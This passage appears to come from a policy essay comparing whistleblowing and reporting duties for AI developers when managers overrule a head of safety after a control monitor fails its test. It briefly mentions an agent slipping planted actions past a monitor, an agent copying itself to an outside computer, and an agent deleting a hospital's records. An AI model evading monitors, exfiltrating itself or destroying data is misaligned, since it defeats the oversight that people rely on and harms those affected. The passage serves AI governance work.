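Each of these designs depends on an authority with technical staff, a secure channel and the power to delay a launch. The United States has no such authority for AI, although the FRONTIER Act would create something close to one.

| | Firm first | Regulator first | Company reports every overruled recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The head of safety | The head of safety | The company, through a named executive who signs |
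| Trigger | A safety control fails its pass mark, managers reject, delay or weaken the fix, and the board does not reverse them | A safety control fails its pass mark, whatever managers decide | Managers reject, delay or weaken any written recommendation from the head of safety |
| Clock | She writes to the board the same day. It has 14 days, or until two days before launch if that is sooner. She then has one business day | 72 hours after the result, with a second report 14 days later | Two business days after the decision, and always before launch |
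| Recipient | The board, then the authority | The authority, with a copy to the board | The authority, with copies to the board and the head of safety |
| Protection | From the day she writes to the board | From the day of the test result | For making a recommendation, and for adding a statement to the company's report |
| When the authority hears in this case | By Tuesday 9 March | By Thursday 4 March | By Friday 5 March |

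### Objections to telling the firm first

In this case, the firm-first duty gives the authority one day before the launch, which is hardly enough time to read the test results, let alone decide whether to intervene. One answer is a standstill, which would bar the company from launching until five business days after the report. The launch would move from 10 to 16 March, a much shorter delay than the four weeks the head of safety asked for. Executives would object that one employee could then hold up the whole company, but she could do so only after a failed test and a refusal by the board, and only once for each defect.

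The chief executive might also dismiss her on 4 March, while the board is still considering her letter and before her duty to report has begun. Protection therefore has to start when she writes to the board, and her deputy should inherit the duty if she leaves. Ganz and Koch recommend that courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Even with that presumption, she might have a lot to lose. Their guide cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, and it is unclear under existing laws whether a dismissed employee can recover lost shares. If she is not a US citizen, she could also lose her visa and struggle to pursue a claim from abroad. Ganz and Koch recommend remedies that explicitly cover the loss of shares and of immigration status.

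Another objection is that the board of an AI company may judge the dispute poorly, because without internal auditors the directors would hear mainly from the executives who rejected the fix. This is a good reason to give the company an audit function, but a weak one for leaving the board out. Some directors would ask for a demonstration of the monitor and then side with the head of safety, and the company would fix the defect without the authority's help. If the directors back the chief executive without asking for a demonstration, the authority still hears about the dispute.

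None of this helps a junior researcher whose head of safety drops the finding. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led effort to build highly general AI, includes a channel for dissent through which concerns must be resolved, not just recorded. A surrogate would argue the researcher's case so that she could stay anonymous. A company could do the same and have the surrogate take an unresolved finding to the board.

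### Objections to telling the regulator first

Test results are often wrong at first. Suppose that on 6 March the team discovers that the monitor had flagged 105 of the 120 actions recorded as missed, but a fault in the test software lost the alerts. The true miss rate is 1.5%, which passes. Under the regulator-first duty, the authority has already spent two days on a false alarm. South Africa's compulsory second report would correct the record here too, but the inspectors would still have lost that time. If every developer reported every failed test, an authority with 20 technical staff could easily face the flood of weak reports that Takáts's model predicts.

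Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report bad results could also lead some developers to avoid rigorous tests. The safety team in this case could have planted 1,000 clumsy actions instead of 1,000 clever ones, and the monitor would have passed. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect a company from legal liability for what it reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that incident reporting may work better for dangers that both companies and regulators want to reduce, or when combined with safe harbours and other incentives. But a company that reports a failed test and then launches anyway should not gain immunity by reporting. The safe harbour could cover the period before the launch and end if the company launches without the fix.

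As with external auditors, telling the regulator first helps most when other firms may share the defect or executives might interfere. If five developers use similar monitors, the regulator could warn the other four on 5 March. A sensible compromise would be to tell the regulator first only when a result is both alarming and hard to misread, such as an agent copying itself to an outside computer.

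### Objections to reporting every overruled recommendation

The people who rejected the advice would write the company's report, and they might describe a 12% miss rate as "88% detection, with further improvements planned". The rule could limit this by requiring them to attach the original recommendation unedited and letting the head of safety add a signed statement. The executive who signs the report should face a personal penalty for knowingly leaving out an overruled recommendation, as an officer does under Part 21.

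Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that resembles this design. Before a company acts on a consequential decision, it would write down the evidence, who challenged the decision, what they said and who decided. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name that person. A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary without the critics' names, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. Reviewers would judge the decision by what people knew at the time. A chief executive who turned out to be wrong would have a defence only if he or she had answered the warning in writing.

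Companies would complain about the volume of reports, because this duty applies to every overruled recommendation, however minor. Suppose a developer's head of safety makes 200 written recommendations a quarter and managers overrule 30, of which five involve a failed test. Most of the 30 reports would need only a line or two. An authority that oversaw five such companies would receive 150 reports a quarter and could start with the 25 that involve failed tests. The volume would be much higher if AI reviewers wrote the recommendations, since they could produce thousands a week. The duty should therefore cover only recommendations that the head of safety has adopted as her own.

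Managers might respond by asking for advice orally, or by agreeing to everything and letting deadlines pass. Safety staff might soften "delay the launch" to "consider further work" to spare their colleagues a filing. Counting a missed deadline as an overruled recommendation would deal with the stalling. Oral advice and softened wording are harder to prevent, but the totals would help inspectors decide where to investigate. If a company reports 200 recommendations and no refusals, either its executives are unusually willing to accept advice or its safety team has stopped asking for anything difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The same log could supply that number, and would also provide the count of refusals, which no bank publishes.

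Lawyers would also worry that the log could be used as evidence against the company. If the agent later deletes a hospital's records, the hospital will want the entry of 5 March to show that the company knew its monitor was faulty. This risk could make executives more careful about overruling safety staff, which would be welcome, but it could also lead them to limit what anyone writes down. Keeping the log confidential between the company and the authority would reduce the second effect, but courts should still be able to order disclosure after serious harm. Otherwise the company could use that confidentiality to hide what it knew.

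### Combining the designs

The head of safety's duty works well as a backup to the company's. The company would have until Friday 5 March to report that it had overruled her. If she had not received her copy of that report by then, she would have until the end of Monday 8 March to send the authority her original recommendation herself. Heads of compliance at Chinese securities firms already have this kind of backup duty, as do American auditors under the last two steps of Section 10A.

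The combination would require less of her than either personal duty alone. She would only have to check whether a document had arrived, not decide whether a 12% miss rate endangers the public or whether the board had taken too long. Her report would also be less of an accusation, since it would repeat what she had already told the executives in writing. They might still resent it, so she would need the same protection for her job, shares and visa.

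The main drawback is that the company would have to report even when its managers were right. In this case the chief executive may well be right, and a four-week delay might not have prevented any harm. But reporting the decision would not reverse it, and the launch would still go ahead on 10 March unless the authority intervened.

A developer that has already promised evaluators employee-like access could also show them its log of overruled safety recommendations and let its head of safety send them any missing entries. It could do this before any law required it. The evaluators could not stop a launch, but they could publish how many recommendations the company had overruled. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators at AI companies to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including recommendations that the company has not yet addressed.
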